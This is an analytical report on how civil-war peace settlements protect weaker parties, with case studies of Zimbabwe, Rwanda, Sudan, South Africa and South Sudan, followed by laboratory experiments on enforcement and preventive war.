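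Two constitutional clauses provided the real protection. For seven years, parliament could change the rules on white representation only if the lower house voted unanimously. For ten years, the same requirement applied to the declaration of rights, which protected private property. The government could take under-used land for settlement, but it had to pay prompt and adequate compensation, and the owner could send the money abroad.

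Walter adds that whites were allowed to keep control of the air force, but the written terms don't promise this. They let the president appoint each service's commander on the prime minister's advice, so white control of the air force depended on the officers who already held the posts.

| Protection for whites | How the government could remove it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seats in the lower house | Unanimous vote until 1987, then 70 votes | Parliament abolished them in 1987 |
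| Property rights, including compensation for land | Unanimous vote until 1990, then 70 votes | Parliament weakened them in 1990, and the government and its supporters took most white-owned farms from 2000 |
| The right to hold a second citizenship | 70 votes from the start | Parliament ended it in the mid-1980s |
| Control of the air force | New appointments | By the late 1980s its commander was Josiah Tungamirai, one of the Patriotic Front's delegates at Lancaster House |

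Parliament abolished the reserved seats soon after the seven-year clause protecting them expired, and the remaining members chose 20 replacements, some of them white. The government broke no promise, because the promise had expired too. The two protections without such a clause were gone within a few years.

A guarantee with an end date still has value. If people value each year at 0.9 times the year before, as in the bargaining example, seven years of protection are worth about 52 percent of permanent protection, and ten years about 65 percent. That might satisfy a farmer close to retirement, but it would do much less for one who hoped to leave the farm to their children.

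Many whites also had British citizenship and could move to Britain. Zimbabwe could not cancel their British passports, even if it stopped recognising them. The constitution also let public servants draw their pensions abroad. A large part of the white population left during the 1980s. A few years of protection gave those who could leave time to see how the new government behaved, and to sell their property and go if they disliked it. The same terms would have been much less reassuring to a minority with nowhere to go.

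### The pact that Rwanda's government signed

Rwanda's civil war began in 1990, when the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up mostly of Tutsi refugees and their children, invaded from Uganda. President Juvénal Habyarimana, a Hutu like most Rwandans, had ruled since 1973. His government and the RPF negotiated in Arusha, Tanzania, and signed their final agreement on August 4, 1993.

They had signed the political terms earlier, in two parts, in October 1992 and January 1993. The president's party got six of the 22 cabinet posts, including defence, and the RPF got five, including the interior ministry. The other 11 went to smaller parties, one of which would supply the prime minister.

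Habyarimana would remain president until elections at the end of the transition, but with little power. Under the *Protocol of Agreement on Power-sharing*, he could not veto laws or cabinet decisions. If he failed to sign a bill or a decree within ten days, the speaker or the prime minister could bring it into force. The cabinet would decide what he said in addresses to the nation. It would also control the army and choose the prefects and mayors who governed the countryside. The Supreme Court could try the president and his ministers for crimes.

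The cabinet was to decide by consensus and, if that failed twice, by a two-thirds majority of the members present. If all 22 attended, 15 votes were enough. The RPF and the smaller parties had 16 between them, so they could outvote the president's party on most matters if they voted together. His party could still block decisions on defence and security, and any change to the peace agreement, because those always needed consensus.

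The military terms were harder on the government's side. The new army and gendarmerie would have 19,000 members, 60 percent from the government's forces and 40 percent from the RPF, and the two sides would divide the command posts equally. The government's army had grown to roughly 30,000 during the war, but only about 11,400 of its men would have places in the new force. Well over half would have had to leave, in a poor country with few other jobs.

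These terms reflected the RPF's military strength, as its offensive in February 1993 had brought it close to the capital, Kigali. They were very generous to a movement whose main supporters, the Tutsi, were a small minority. Many people around Habyarimana feared that the RPF would use its half of the army's command to take the rest, which is the danger Paine describes in power sharing generally. Their fears grew in October 1993, when Tutsi soldiers in neighbouring Burundi murdered that country's first elected Hutu president.

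### The UN force

Both sides asked for a guarantor, and the agreement called for a neutral international force. The parties wanted it to guarantee security throughout the country, help find hidden weapons and disarm militias. Peace Accords Matrix's *Detailed Implementation Timeline* lists the force's deployment first among the steps to complete before people displaced by the war could return in an organised way, ahead of the separation of the armies and the creation of the new government.

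The transitional government was due within 37 days, by September 10. The UN Security Council did not approve a guarantor force until October 5, after the deadline had passed. The force, called the UN Assistance Mission for Rwanda (UNAMIR), could have up to 2,548 soldiers. Its mandate was much narrower than the parties had requested. It would monitor the ceasefire and contribute to security in Kigali, inside a zone where the parties had agreed to control weapons.

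In December 1993, once UN troops had arrived, the RPF rebels sent 600 soldiers to Kigali, deep in government territory, to protect their politicians there. This fits Walter's theory well, since the rebels had the most reason to fear a surprise attack. But the government's side stalled. Two of the smaller parties had split into factions for and against the RPF, and each faction claimed the party's posts. The quarrel mattered because, in a full cabinet, the president's party needed only two more votes to block a two-thirds majority.

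Delay also did the government little harm. PA-X's *Peace Agreement between the Government of the Republic of Rwanda* records that, under Article 8 of the treaty, the existing government would stay in office until the new one was ready, so the people who stood to lose most from the transition kept their jobs for as long as they could prevent it.

In January 1994 an informant told UNAMIR's commander, Roméo Dallaire, that militias were hiding weapons, preparing to kill Tutsi, and planning to murder Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would pull out. Dallaire proposed to seize the weapons, but UN headquarters told him that this went beyond his mandate.

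On April 6 someone shot down the president's plane, killing him. The next day soldiers murdered the prime minister and ten Belgian peacekeepers sent to protect her. Belgium withdrew its battalion, the best equipped in the force, and on April 21 the Security Council cut UNAMIR to about 270 people. Over roughly a hundred days, soldiers, militias and civilians killed well over half a million people, most of them Tutsi. In May the Council voted to send 5,500 troops, but most arrived after the RPF had won the war in July and ended the genocide.

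### Was the guarantor too weak?

UNAMIR met none of Walter's three conditions. Few of the states behind it had much at stake in Rwanda. The UN Security Council approved it two days after the start of a battle in Somalia that killed 18 American soldiers, and the United States had become very wary of peacekeeping. The force had no authority to punish an army of 30,000, and was too small and too lightly armed to do so.

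The small force was meant to signal resolve, but it did more harm than good and did not work as a trip wire. When soldiers killed the Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew its troops, as the people who planned the attack had predicted. They had some reason to expect this, since the United States had announced its withdrawal from Somalia within days of losing soldiers there.

On this reading, Rwanda supports Walter's theory, because the parties asked for a strong guarantor, got a weak one, and went back to war. Dallaire later argued that about 5,000 well-equipped troops with a clear mandate could have prevented much of the killing. He may be right about the killing, but getting the government's side to carry out the pact might have taken far more.

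The comparison with Zimbabwe also complicates this explanation. Britain's force was about half the size of UNAMIR, and it too carried weapons only for self-defence. Britain had the advantage of governing the country during the transition, while the UN did not govern Rwanda. Britain also faced an easier problem, because no powerful group in Zimbabwe had decided it would be better off destroying the settlement.

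### A faction with nothing to gain

The second reading focuses on the people who organised the killing, including army officers, officials and politicians close to Habyarimana, and an extremist Hutu party that had no seat in the new cabinet. Their incomes and safety depended on controlling the state, and the pact would take away their appointments, send many of their soldiers home and expose some of them to prosecution. The six cabinet posts given to the president's party did not benefit members of his circle who would not get one.

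Walter's theory is about parties who want a settlement but fear that the other side will break it. This faction also had reason to fear a settlement that everyone honored. A guarantor could not reassure it by promising to enforce the terms, because enforcement would make its losses more certain.

This makes a guarantor's task harder, as some invented numbers illustrate. In the earlier bargaining example, an expected penalty of 20 was enough to stop the government from attacking. Suppose instead that a faction inside the government receives only 5 from the settlement and expects 50 from wrecking it. The expected penalty must now be 45, so if the guarantor has a one-in-ten chance of acting, the actual penalty would have to be 450 instead of 200.

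The timing gives this reading some support. Extremists had begun to train militias before the Security Council created UNAMIR, so the force's weakness cannot have been their original motive. The RPF's behaviour also supports this reading, because the same small force was enough for the rebels, who feared an attack, but not for the extremists, who feared the pact.

However, the pact let the president's party keep the defence ministry, a veto over security matters and three-fifths of the soldiers. Zimbabwe's whites had none of these in writing and still accepted their settlement. The two groups probably responded differently because of what each could keep after losing power. A white farmer still had a farm, and often a foreign passport, whereas a Rwandan officer or official who owed his position to the regime might have had no other livelihood. If he had taken part in earlier killings of Tutsi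 civilians, he also had to worry about a trial.

The two readings are compatible, since the pact helps explain why the faction wanted to destroy the settlement and the guarantor's weakness helps explain why it thought it could succeed. The faction's plan to kill Belgian soldiers suggests that its leaders saw even UNAMIR as an obstacle. A force they could not frighten away might have deterred some of them, but it would have had to stay for as long as they were strong enough to try again.

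The alternative was to make the settlement less frightening to them, for example with a slower reduction of the army, pensions for discharged soldiers, or safe exile for the leaders. Each of these would have required concessions from the RPF or money from foreign donors, and safe exile would have meant protecting people who may already have been responsible for killings. Nobody knows whether it would have worked. Some of the extremists wanted a country without Tutsi, and no division of posts or money could have satisfied them.

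## Case studies of power sharing in Sudan, South Africa and South Sudan

The power-sharing pacts in Sudan, South Africa and South Sudan lasted long enough for the balance of power to change, so they are evidence of how well such terms protect a side that later weakens. Rwanda's pact is not, because its power-sharing government never took office. In the three countries, the protections that survived were mostly ones the weaker side could use without the stronger side's help, though South Africa is a partial exception.

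### Southern Sudan's self-rule, 1972 to 1983

Sudan's first civil war was between a government in Khartoum, run by Arabic-speaking Muslims from the north, and rebels from the south, where most people were neither Arab nor Muslim. By 1972 it had lasted about 17 years. President Jaafar Nimeiri, an army officer who had seized power in 1969, had fought the north's largest religious movement in 1970 and survived a communist coup in 1971. He needed new allies, and he gained some by making peace with the south. His position closely fits Fearon's account of a government that makes promises while it is temporarily weak.

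The two sides reached an agreement in Addis Ababa in February 1972. It joined three southern provinces into one region with its own elected assembly and executive. The region could raise taxes and had a claim to some of the revenue the central government collected there. The army in the south would have 12,000 men, half of them southerners, and former rebels filled most of the southerners' places. Changing the law on self-rule required a three-quarters majority in parliament and then the approval of two-thirds of southern voters in a referendum.

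The government in Khartoum kept control over most of these protections. The president formally appointed the head of the southern executive. The region raised little money of its own and depended on central government payments that often fell short. The southern soldiers belonged to the national army, so its high command could move them.

The outside guarantee was weak. Walter reports that the rebels delayed signing until Ethiopia's emperor, Haile Selassie, personally guaranteed their safety while the parties carried out the agreement. His promise covered the first two years, when the rebels were most exposed, but army officers overthrew him in 1974 and nobody replaced the guarantee. Ethiopia's new rulers armed southern rebels after 1983 as part of their own quarrel with Khartoum, but by then the agreement had already collapsed.

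### How Khartoum took self-rule back

Nimeiri needed the south less after 1977, when he made peace with his main northern opponents, many of whom had never liked the agreement. The American company Chevron began finding oil in Sudan in 1978, and some of the richest fields were near Bentiu, in the south. In 1980 the government tried to redraw the regional boundary to put these fields in the north. Southern protests stopped that plan, but the government then decided to build the refinery in the north, and later to pipe the crude oil to the Red Sea instead.

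Nimeiri dissolved the southern assembly in 1980 and again in 1981, when he put a general in charge of the region. In June 1983 he split the region by decree into three weaker ones, without the referendum that the law required. Some southerners welcomed the split, including Joseph Lagu, who had led the rebels in 1972. Lagu came from one of the smaller southern peoples and wanted protection from the Dinka, the largest. The disagreement among southerners made it easier for Nimeiri to ignore the law.

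Southerners' positions in the army gave the south a way to fight back. In May 1983 the garrison at Bor mutinied after refusing an order to move north. John Garang, an army officer and former rebel, formed the Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army (SPLM/A) around mutineers like these. The war that followed lasted until 2005 and killed perhaps two million people, most of them through hunger and disease.

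The south could therefore do Khartoum serious harm if it broke the agreement, but this did not deter Nimeiri. He may have underestimated the harm or hoped to move the southern troops before they could react. Moving them also gave the soldiers a reason to fight at once, because they could see that they would soon be unable to resist.

In the earlier bargaining example, the settlement held if the rebels' chance of winning a new war was between 30 and 50 percent. Suppose oil doubles the prize from 100 to 200, while the 40/60 split and the costs of war stay the same. The government now gains by attacking if the rebels' chance is below 35 percent, and the rebels gain by attacking if it is above 45 percent. The range in which the settlement holds has halved, even though neither side's strength has changed.

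Oil was probably not the only cause of the breakdown. Nimeiri had turned back towards his northern opponents before anyone found oil, and Sudan exported none until 1999.

### What the south added in 2005

Southern leaders negotiated with this history in mind. After more than a decade of talks, Khartoum and the SPLM/A signed the Comprehensive Peace Agreement in January 2005. It again gave the south its own government, but this time also an army, a fixed share of oil money and a referendum on independence.

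| | 1972 agreement | 2005 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Southerners filled half the places in the national army's southern command | The SPLM/A kept its own army, alongside joint units with 39,000 soldiers |
| Money | Regional taxes and payments from Khartoum | About half the net revenue from southern oil |
| Way out | None | A vote on independence after six years |
| Outside support | Haile Selassie's personal promise | A UN mission of up to 10,000 troops, with pressure from the United States, Britain, Norway and Sudan's neighbours |

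The two armies would merge only if southerners voted to stay in Sudan. The south therefore did not have to disarm before it knew whether it would need its army, which removed most of the danger that Walter's theory describes.

The oil money mattered just as much because it paid for that army. In 2006 the southern government used its income to absorb southern militias that Khartoum had previously armed. Kurtz (2026) also notes in *Peace in Crisis* that rising oil revenues helped both governments buy the support of armed groups and urban elites. Khartoum and the south both grew richer after 2005, so the south did not weaken relative to Khartoum as it had in the 1970s.

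Both sides were slow to carry out some of the terms. In October 2007 the SPLM left the national government, complaining that Khartoum still had more than 15,000 troops in the southern oilfields and had ignored the terms on Abyei, a disputed border district. It said it was not returning to war. The two sides made a new deal within about two months, and the northern troops left in January 2008. The SPLM could walk out because it still had a government, an income and an army in the south. If the coalition had controlled all the money and soldiers, the SPLM might have lost everything by leaving.

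Southerners voted in January 2011, and almost 99 percent chose independence. Khartoum recognised the new state of South Sudan that July. Kurtz credits this success to several favourable conditions, including reconciliation between the Dinka and the Nuer, the two largest southern peoples, the support of all Sudan's neighbours, and strong American leadership. Because these conditions also helped, the vote alone cannot explain why the agreement held.

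However, Khartoum did not treat every promise in the agreement the same way. Abyei was supposed to hold its own vote on whether to join the south. The two sides could not agree on who was eligible, northern troops seized the main town in May 2011, and the vote never took place. The people of Blue Nile and the Nuba Mountains, many of whom had fought for the SPLM/A, were promised only "popular consultations" about their future inside the north. Fighting returned to both areas in 2011.

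The same foreign sponsors backed all of these promises, so differences in outside pressure probably do not explain the results. The south controlled most of the territory it took out of Sudan, whereas the people of Abyei could not hold a recognised vote without Khartoum's agreement. Khartoum also had more to lose by fighting for the whole south than by seizing one district.

Sudan and South Sudan each kept some power over the other after they separated. The south had about three-quarters of the oil, but the only pipelines ran through the north. South Sudan could shut down its own oil production without anyone's permission, and in January 2012 it did so to gain leverage in a dispute over pipeline fees. Both economies suffered badly, and the two governments reached an agreement in September.

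Hoddie describes an argument that regional autonomy tends to be unstable, because the region eventually demands its own state or the national government reabsorbs it. Both happened in southern Sudan, which lost its self-rule to the national government in 1983 and, after regaining it, became independent in 2011. Independence was plainly better for the southerners, even though it also ended the power-sharing arrangement.

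### South Africa's sunset terms

White South Africans had no comparable region with which they could secede. They were little more than a tenth of the population and lived throughout the country. Under apartheid, the system of racial rule that the National Party had built since 1948, they held nearly all political power. President F. W. de Klerk's government began negotiating with Nelson Mandela's African National Congress (ANC) in 1990, and both sides knew that a free election would put the ANC in office.

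Some datasets do not count South Africa's conflict as a civil war, because the ANC's armed campaign against the government killed far fewer than 1,000 people a year in battle. Most of the roughly 14,000 people who died in political violence between 1990 and 1994 died in fighting among black political movements, sometimes with the security forces involved. The case is still useful for studying a declining party, but it is weaker evidence of what reassures an army that has just fought a full-scale war.

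The National Party first asked for permanent power sharing. In 1991 it proposed a presidency shared by the leaders of the largest parties, and an upper house of parliament in which smaller parties would have extra weight. The ANC refused to give a minority a lasting veto. In 1992 Joe Slovo, a leader of the South African Communist Party and an ally of Mandela, suggested a compromise in which the ANC would accept compulsory power sharing for a fixed number of years and protect the jobs or pensions of existing civil servants. He reasoned that the ANC had not defeated the government and could not expect it to surrender. People came to call such temporary concessions "sunset" clauses.

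Under South Africa's interim constitution of 1993, any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly (5 percent) could claim cabinet posts in proportion to its seats. A party with at least 80 seats could name a deputy president. These rules were to apply until 1999.

In the April 1994 election, the ANC won 252 seats, the National Party 82 and the Inkatha Freedom Party, a mainly Zulu movement, 43. Together they held 377 seats, so the National Party's proportional share of the 27 cabinet posts was 82 ÷ 377 × 27, or about 5.9. The National Party got six posts, the ANC 18 and Inkatha three. De Klerk became one of two deputy presidents.

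These posts guaranteed the National Party a say in cabinet decisions but no veto. The constitution required the cabinet to work in a spirit of consensus while also governing effectively, and the ANC had enough ministers to win any vote.

The protection lasted only two years, because the National Party gave it up. In May 1996 an elected assembly adopted the text of a permanent constitution, which did not require power sharing after 1999. De Klerk announced the next day that his party would leave the government, and it left at the end of June. He said the country needed a strong opposition. The ANC filled the vacant posts. The National Party's share of the vote fell from 20 percent in 1994 to 7 percent in 1999, and the party disbanded in 2005.

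Inkatha stayed, and the ANC kept its leader in the cabinet until 2004, five years after the rule entitling him to a post expired. Inkatha had a regional stronghold in KwaZulu-Natal, where its supporters had fought the ANC's for years, so leaving it out was risky. The National Party's departure was much less dangerous for the ANC. This suggests that a party's ability to cause trouble did more to keep it in the cabinet than the written rule, though Mandela and his successor also wanted reconciliation with Inkatha for its own sake.

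### Why a declining party accepted an expiry date

With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, five years of guaranteed cabinet posts are worth about 41 percent of permanent ones. Most of what white South Africans wanted to keep was outside the cabinet, which may be why they accepted this seemingly small share in exchange for giving up control of a state that still had the strongest army in the region.

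White South Africans owned most of the country's businesses and commercial farmland, and filled most skilled jobs. The new government needed the taxes, exports and investment they provided, so it had its own reasons not to drive them away. The interim constitution also protected property and pensions and provided for an amnesty for political crimes. Most South African officers and officials could expect to keep their homes, savings and freedom, unlike their counterparts in Rwanda.

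The South African government also had less to gain from fighting than the rebels in the bargaining example. A declining party has a good reason to fight early only if victory would stop its decline. Defeating the ANC would not have made whites a larger share of the population or ended foreign sanctions, and it would probably have damaged the economy their wealth depended on. Their bargaining position was likely to worsen each year, which was a reason to settle early. In a referendum in March 1992, 69 percent of white voters supported continuing the negotiations.

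National Party leaders may also have misjudged the deal. They hoped to win more black votes than they did, and they tried to write power sharing into the permanent constitution. So their agreement does not prove that a well-informed party would have accepted the same terms.

The expiry date also made it easier for the ANC to sign. The party had to share the cabinet for only five years, until the next election, whereas a permanent minority veto could have blocked the reforms that the ANC's supporters had fought for. Zimbabwe's reserved white seats had worked in a similar way.

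The protections that lasted longest were rights held by every citizen. Changing the property clause in South Africa's permanent constitution requires two-thirds of the National Assembly, or 267 votes. In 2021 an ANC amendment to let the state take land without compensation in some cases received 204. The government later pursued the same aim through an ordinary law, which President Cyril Ramaphosa signed in January 2025, so the clause may protect owners less than the failed vote suggests. Even so, more than 30 years after the end of white rule, white people still own much of the country's farmland.

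White command of the army was less secure. Hoddie cites South Africa's integrated army as an example of military power sharing. Its first chief, Georg Meiring, had led the old white-run force. He resigned in 1998 after passing on a false report of a planned coup, and a former commander from the ANC's armed wing replaced him. As in Zimbabwe, the elected government controlled appointments, so white officers could not ensure that one of them would succeed Meiring.

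### South Sudan's two pacts

Independence settled the south's dispute with Khartoum, but the 2005 agreement did little to protect southerners from one another. Kurtz notes that it excluded other parties and armed groups, and strengthened the idea that a single movement should dominate in each half of the country. In December 2013 war broke out between forces loyal to President Salva Kiir, a Dinka, and followers of his former vice-president, Riek Machar, a Nuer.

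Neighbouring states led the mediation, and some of them also took part in the war. Uganda backed Kiir, and Sudan backed Machar's movement, the SPLM/A-in-Opposition. Kiir signed a peace agreement in August 2015 only after heavy American pressure, and he attached his own conditions. The agreement gave Machar's movement ten of the 30 ministries and made him first vice-president. The two armies would stay separate at first and merge later.

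Machar returned to the capital, Juba, in April 2016 with little more than a thousand soldiers. Kiir had a much larger force nearby. With both armies in the same city, each had to worry that the other would strike first, and neither could retreat behind a defensible border. Fighting broke out in July, and Machar fled into the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Kiir then gave Machar's post to Taban Deng Gai, who had been Machar's chief negotiator. A quota protects a group only if the group can choose who fills it. Members of the opposition still held many of the posts reserved for them, but Kiir had chosen which faction would represent the opposition.

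The presidents of Sudan and Uganda personally brokered a second agreement in 2018, which repeated much of the first. Machar became first vice-president again when the two sides formed a government in 2020, but his movement's share of the cabinet fell from ten ministries out of 30 to nine out of 35. The agreement called for a single national force of about 83,000 soldiers and police. The first unified troops did not graduate until 2022. In August 2026, *South Sudan Political Parties Commit to Peaceful Political Competition* (Addamah, 2026) still listed unification among the tasks the parties had not completed.

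Machar's movement kept its own fighters, as the south had in 2005, but unlike the south it had no secure income to pay them, because Kiir's government controlled the oil money. According to Kurtz, the government recruited opposition commanders and had them fight their former comrades. This let it describe some of the clashes as quarrels within the opposition and keep up the "fiction that the peace agreement is holding".

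As Machar's movement weakened, its share of posts under the 2018 agreement became worth more than what it could have won in new talks, so it held on to the agreement and did not want to renegotiate. Like the declining rebel movement in the earlier example, it now depended on the government's willingness to leave the terms unchanged.

### The breakdown since 2025

Fighting between the two sides escalated in early 2025. In March the authorities put Machar under house arrest in Juba. Prosecutors charged him over an attack on an army garrison in the northeastern town of Nasir, and Kiir then suspended him from office in September. ABC News' *South Sudan postpones first national elections again, to February 2027* (2026) lists treason, murder and crimes against humanity among the charges against Machar and seven co-defendants, all of whom deny them. Whether or not he is guilty, the trial has removed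 the leader of the weaker party from the government and made it hard for him to run for president.

The outside guarantors did not stop this. Omar al-Bashir, the Sudanese president who had helped to broker the 2018 agreement, lost power in 2019, and Sudan itself has been at war since 2023. Uganda, the other guarantor, sent troops in March 2025 to support Kiir, whose side it might have had to punish.

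South Sudan also has one of the UN's largest peacekeeping missions and a separate body that monitors the agreement. The heads of both warned in 2025 that the peace could collapse completely. Kurtz writes that Kiir faced only verbal protests over Machar's arrest. The monitors therefore gave everyone good information about the violations, but nobody who could impose a penalty was willing to do so. The UN mission may still have saved many lives, since protecting civilians was a large part of its work, but it did not protect Machar's share of power.

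By August 2026 Kiir was proposing talks among the parties. Machar's movement refused to let him lead them, and allAfrica's *South Sudan* (2026) reports that the movement asked for a neutral venue and regional or international mediators. It had got neither by September 22, when Kiir dissolved the unity government, the national legislature and the state governments, and appointed caretaker ministers.

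Whether this broke the 2018 agreement is disputed. ABC News' *South Sudan president dissolves transitional government ahead of delayed elections* (2026) notes that the road map to elections provided for the transitional government to end. But it also quotes Abraham Awolich, a South Sudanese policy analyst, who argues that ending it in a single step without a new political settlement violates the agreement. His objection is persuasive, because the agreement was supposed to produce a unified army and a permanent constitution before the old protections ended, and it had produced neither.

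In November the election commission moved the vote from December 22 to February 11, 2027, without giving a reason. RFI's *South Sudan Postpones First National Elections Until February* (2026) describes increasingly deadly clashes between government forces and Machar's followers in the preceding months. The head of the UN mission told the Security Council that parties other than Kiir's had campaigned little. In early December Machar's trial was still under way, and after the defence complained of intimidation, the presiding judge warned security agencies not to keep the public out, according to Diarra's *South Sudan Judge Warns Security Forces* (2026).

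### Which protections lasted

The weaker side's protections in these countries differed in how much they required from the stronger side:

| Protection | What it required from the stronger side | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Sudan's regional government, 1972 | Obeying the law on self-rule | Nimeiri broke it up by decree in 1983 |
| Southern places in Sudan's army, 1972 | Leaving southern units where they were | Khartoum tried to move them, and some mutinied |
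| The south's own army, 2005 | Very little once the south had oil money | It survived and became South Sudan's army |
| The south's vote on independence, 2005 | Allowing the vote and accepting the result | Khartoum did both in 2011 |
| Abyei's vote, 2005 | Agreeing on who could vote | The promised vote never took place |
| The National Party's cabinet posts, 1994 | Following the cabinet rules until 1999 | The party left in 1996 |
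| Property rights in South Africa | Respecting the courts and the two-thirds rule | The constitutional clause is still in force |
| Machar's office and his movement's posts, 2018 | Keeping the unity government in place | Kiir suspended Machar in 2025 and dissolved the government in 2026 |

Arms and territory did not guarantee that power sharing would last. Southern soldiers could not save the 1972 agreement, and Machar's fighters could not keep him in office. The south did better after 2005 because oil income kept its army together, and the army held the territory that contained the oil.

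The SPLM/A's strength in 2005, rather than the terms, may explain part of the contrast. But the oil money and the right to keep an army helped preserve that strength for six years, whereas Machar's movement lost much of its strength while waiting for the 2018 agreement to take effect.

South Africa's property clause lasted even though it depended on the cooperation of the courts and the elected government. It was easier to sustain than a white quota because it also protected black homeowners, foreign investors and the new elite. A declining party may therefore be safer with a right that the stronger side's own supporters want to keep. Such a right cannot protect everything the party values, because the majority has no similar reason to preserve a minority's share of political power.

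### Exit rights and expiry dates

An exit right lets a party leave the shared arrangement and take something with it. It can protect that party by giving it somewhere safe to go and by threatening the other side with a loss. The south's exit right did both, because the south had its own territory and supplied most of Sudan's oil. The National Party could leave the cabinet at any time, but the ANC could govern without it.

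A written right to leave is not enough, because the stronger side may still gain by attacking a weakened partner as it leaves. Such a promise came to little in South Africa, where negotiators agreed to set up a council to study a separate Afrikaner homeland in order to bring right-wing Afrikaners into the 1994 election. Afrikaners were not a majority in any large part of the country, and the homeland was never created.

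Kurtz also notes that a vote on independence cannot solve conflicts over how a whole country is governed. Machar wanted power in Juba, so the secession of a Nuer province could not have resolved the conflict. Secession can also leave former allies behind, as South Sudan's did in Blue Nile and the Nuba Mountains.

Expiry dates carry a different risk, because the stronger side may only have to wait for the protection to end. They are easier to accept if something useful must happen before then. South Africa's negotiators gave the elected assembly two years to write a permanent constitution and bound it to principles they had already agreed. The Constitutional Court checked the text against those principles and sent it back once for changes. The courts and the bill of rights were already working by the time compulsory power sharing was due to end in 1999.

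South Sudan's leaders had no comparable fixed deadline. They extended the transition twice, by two years each time, which Kurtz says weakened the opposition. Each extension let opposition members keep their posts longer, but it also gave Kiir more time to win over the opposition's commanders while the unified army remained unfinished.

It also matters whether both sides' privileges expire together. In South Africa, the 1999 election ended the terms of Mandela and his ministers as well as the smaller parties' right to cabinet posts. Xinhua's *South Sudan president dissolves transitional gov't ahead of December elections* (2026) reports that South Sudan's parliament changed the election law the day before Kiir dissolved the government. The new law removed all the vice-presidents appointed under the 2018 agreement but let the president stay in office until the election produced a successor.

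## Experiments on commitment and on support for peace terms

Experimenters can decide at random who gets a guarantee, which avoids the selection problems that weaken the historical studies. In laboratory bargaining games, they have students divide money with a partner who is about to become stronger. In survey experiments, they ask people in divided countries which peace terms they would accept.

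### A promise that a computer enforces

*Rationalist Causes of War* (Quek 2013) reports the most direct laboratory test. Seventy Harvard students played in pairs for a prize of 10 points. The rising player demanded a share, and the declining player could accept or go to war, which would leave each with 3 points. If the declining player accepted, the balance of power shifted, so that a war would now leave the rising player with 5 points and the declining player with 1. In half the rounds the rising player could then make a new demand, and in the other half the computer held the rising player to the first one.

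Pairs fought in 59 percent of rounds without enforcement and 20 percent with it. Power shifted in both versions, so the difference must come from the rising player's freedom to change the terms. Halfway through, Quek switched the two conditions. War rose from 22 to 67 percent of rounds among the players who lost enforcement and fell from 63 to 25 percent among those who gained it.

The declining players had good reason to be suspicious. In the unenforced rounds they accepted the first demand 82 times, and the rising player then made them a worse offer 93 percent of the time. Most of the cheated players accepted the worse offer if it was still worth more than war. Threatening to fight later could not have deterred the cheating, because by then fighting would have hurt them more than giving in.

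Quek also didn't tell half of the students how many points a war would take from their opponent. This made little difference to how often they fought, which fits Fearon's view that misjudgement is a poor explanation for long wars. But the hidden amount was never more than 4 points, and both players always knew how strong the other was, so the experiment didn't test the most dangerous things that real enemies conceal.

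Quek (2015) added a case study of Japan in 1941 to *Rationalist Experiments on War* to see whether leaders reason in a similar way. After the United States cut off the oil Japan depended on, Japanese leaders could expect their country to grow weaker, and they moved quickly towards war.

The computer in Quek's game is a better guarantor than any state could be. It has no interests, never withdraws, and makes cheating impossible instead of punishing it. In the earlier formula, the probability that it acts is 1. The fall from 59 to 20 percent is therefore probably close to the most an outside guarantee could achieve in this game. Quek reports that peace was also more likely when players managed to set up enforcement themselves, though the pairs who did so may have been more peaceful to begin with.

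### When the promise is too small

Binding promises helped less in a larger experiment, with 470 students in Nanjing. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) gave each pair 10 tokens to divide in each of two stages. The player whose power was declining could attack in either stage. An attack in the first stage had an 80 percent chance of winning all 20 tokens, and one in the second had a 30 percent chance. An attack cost both players 5 tokens.

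Attacking at once was worth 11 tokens on average (0.8 × 20, less 5), but the rising player had only 10 to give away in the first stage. Even Powell's payment in advance would therefore fall short. The researchers then changed one feature of the game at a time:

| Version of the game | Does the model predict an attack in the first stage? | Rounds in which the declining player attacked in the first stage |
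|---|---|---|
| Basic game | Yes | 57% |
| Declining player's first-stage chance of winning is 70%, not 80% | No | 41% |
| Rising player's second offer is binding | No | 44% |
| Players can exchange messages first | Yes | 29% |
| The same two players meet in all 20 rounds | Yes | 37% |
| An attack costs each player 9 tokens | No | 27% |
| An attack costs each player 1 token | Yes | 72% |

The model predicts an attack either every time or never, but the students were much less consistent. Some probably preferred a safe 10 tokens to a gamble worth 11, while others turned down offers they thought were unfair.

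A binding second offer reduced attacks only from 57 to 44 percent, largely because many of the offers, though believable, were too low to make peace better than war. In 42 percent of rounds with a binding offer, the rising player promised less than 11 tokens in total. The declining player attacked in 60 percent of those rounds, compared with 32 percent when the total was 11 or more.

This may explain why enforcement worked so much better at Harvard. An equal split there gave the declining player 5 points, compared with 3 from fighting. In Nanjing, an equal split gave the declining player 10 tokens, but attacking gave 11, so the rising player had to offer more than half to someone who would soon be weaker. A declining party that is still strong may face the same problem in peace talks. The other side may see the terms the declining party needs as much too generous, and a guarantor cannot help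 until both sides have agreed to them.

Players attacked much less often when attacking cost more, as the bargaining model would predict. Declining players who received all 10 tokens in the first stage attacked 65 percent of the time when an attack cost 1 token, but only 8 percent of the time when it cost 9.

Letting players exchange messages for two minutes before each round cut attacks roughly in half, although the messages were not binding. Many pairs seem to have used the time to agree on an equal split. Abbink and colleagues see this as encouraging for diplomacy, but enemies in civil wars often talk for months before they sign, and many of their agreements collapse anyway, so real settlements may already include most of this benefit. Mediation may not add much either. In another laboratory game, players were more honest about their strength with a mediator than with each other, but a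 mediator without enforcement power did not make peace more frequent.

### Does a longer future help?

People often behave better towards someone they will meet again. In the Nanjing experiment, the attack rate fell from 57 to 37 percent when the same two players stayed together. But *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) found that a longer future can make conflict more likely.

In Tingley's game, which 72 students played, the rising player's chance of winning a fight went from 30 to 70 percent after the first period and stayed there. The winner of a fight kept the whole prize in every later period. After each period, the game had a 30 percent chance of continuing for half of the students and a 70 percent chance for the other half. In the model, a first offer of 73 percent of the prize should keep the peace when the chance of continuing is 30 percent, but no first offer is large enough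 when it is 70 percent.

The second time through, students rejected 51 percent of first offers when the future was short and 63 percent when it was long. That gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08). It was much clearer for generous offers (at least 70 percent of the prize). Students rejected 35 percent of these when the future was short and 61 percent when it was long. The difference was smaller the first time through, so students seem to have needed some practice to see the danger. Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas independently found the same pattern in a different game.

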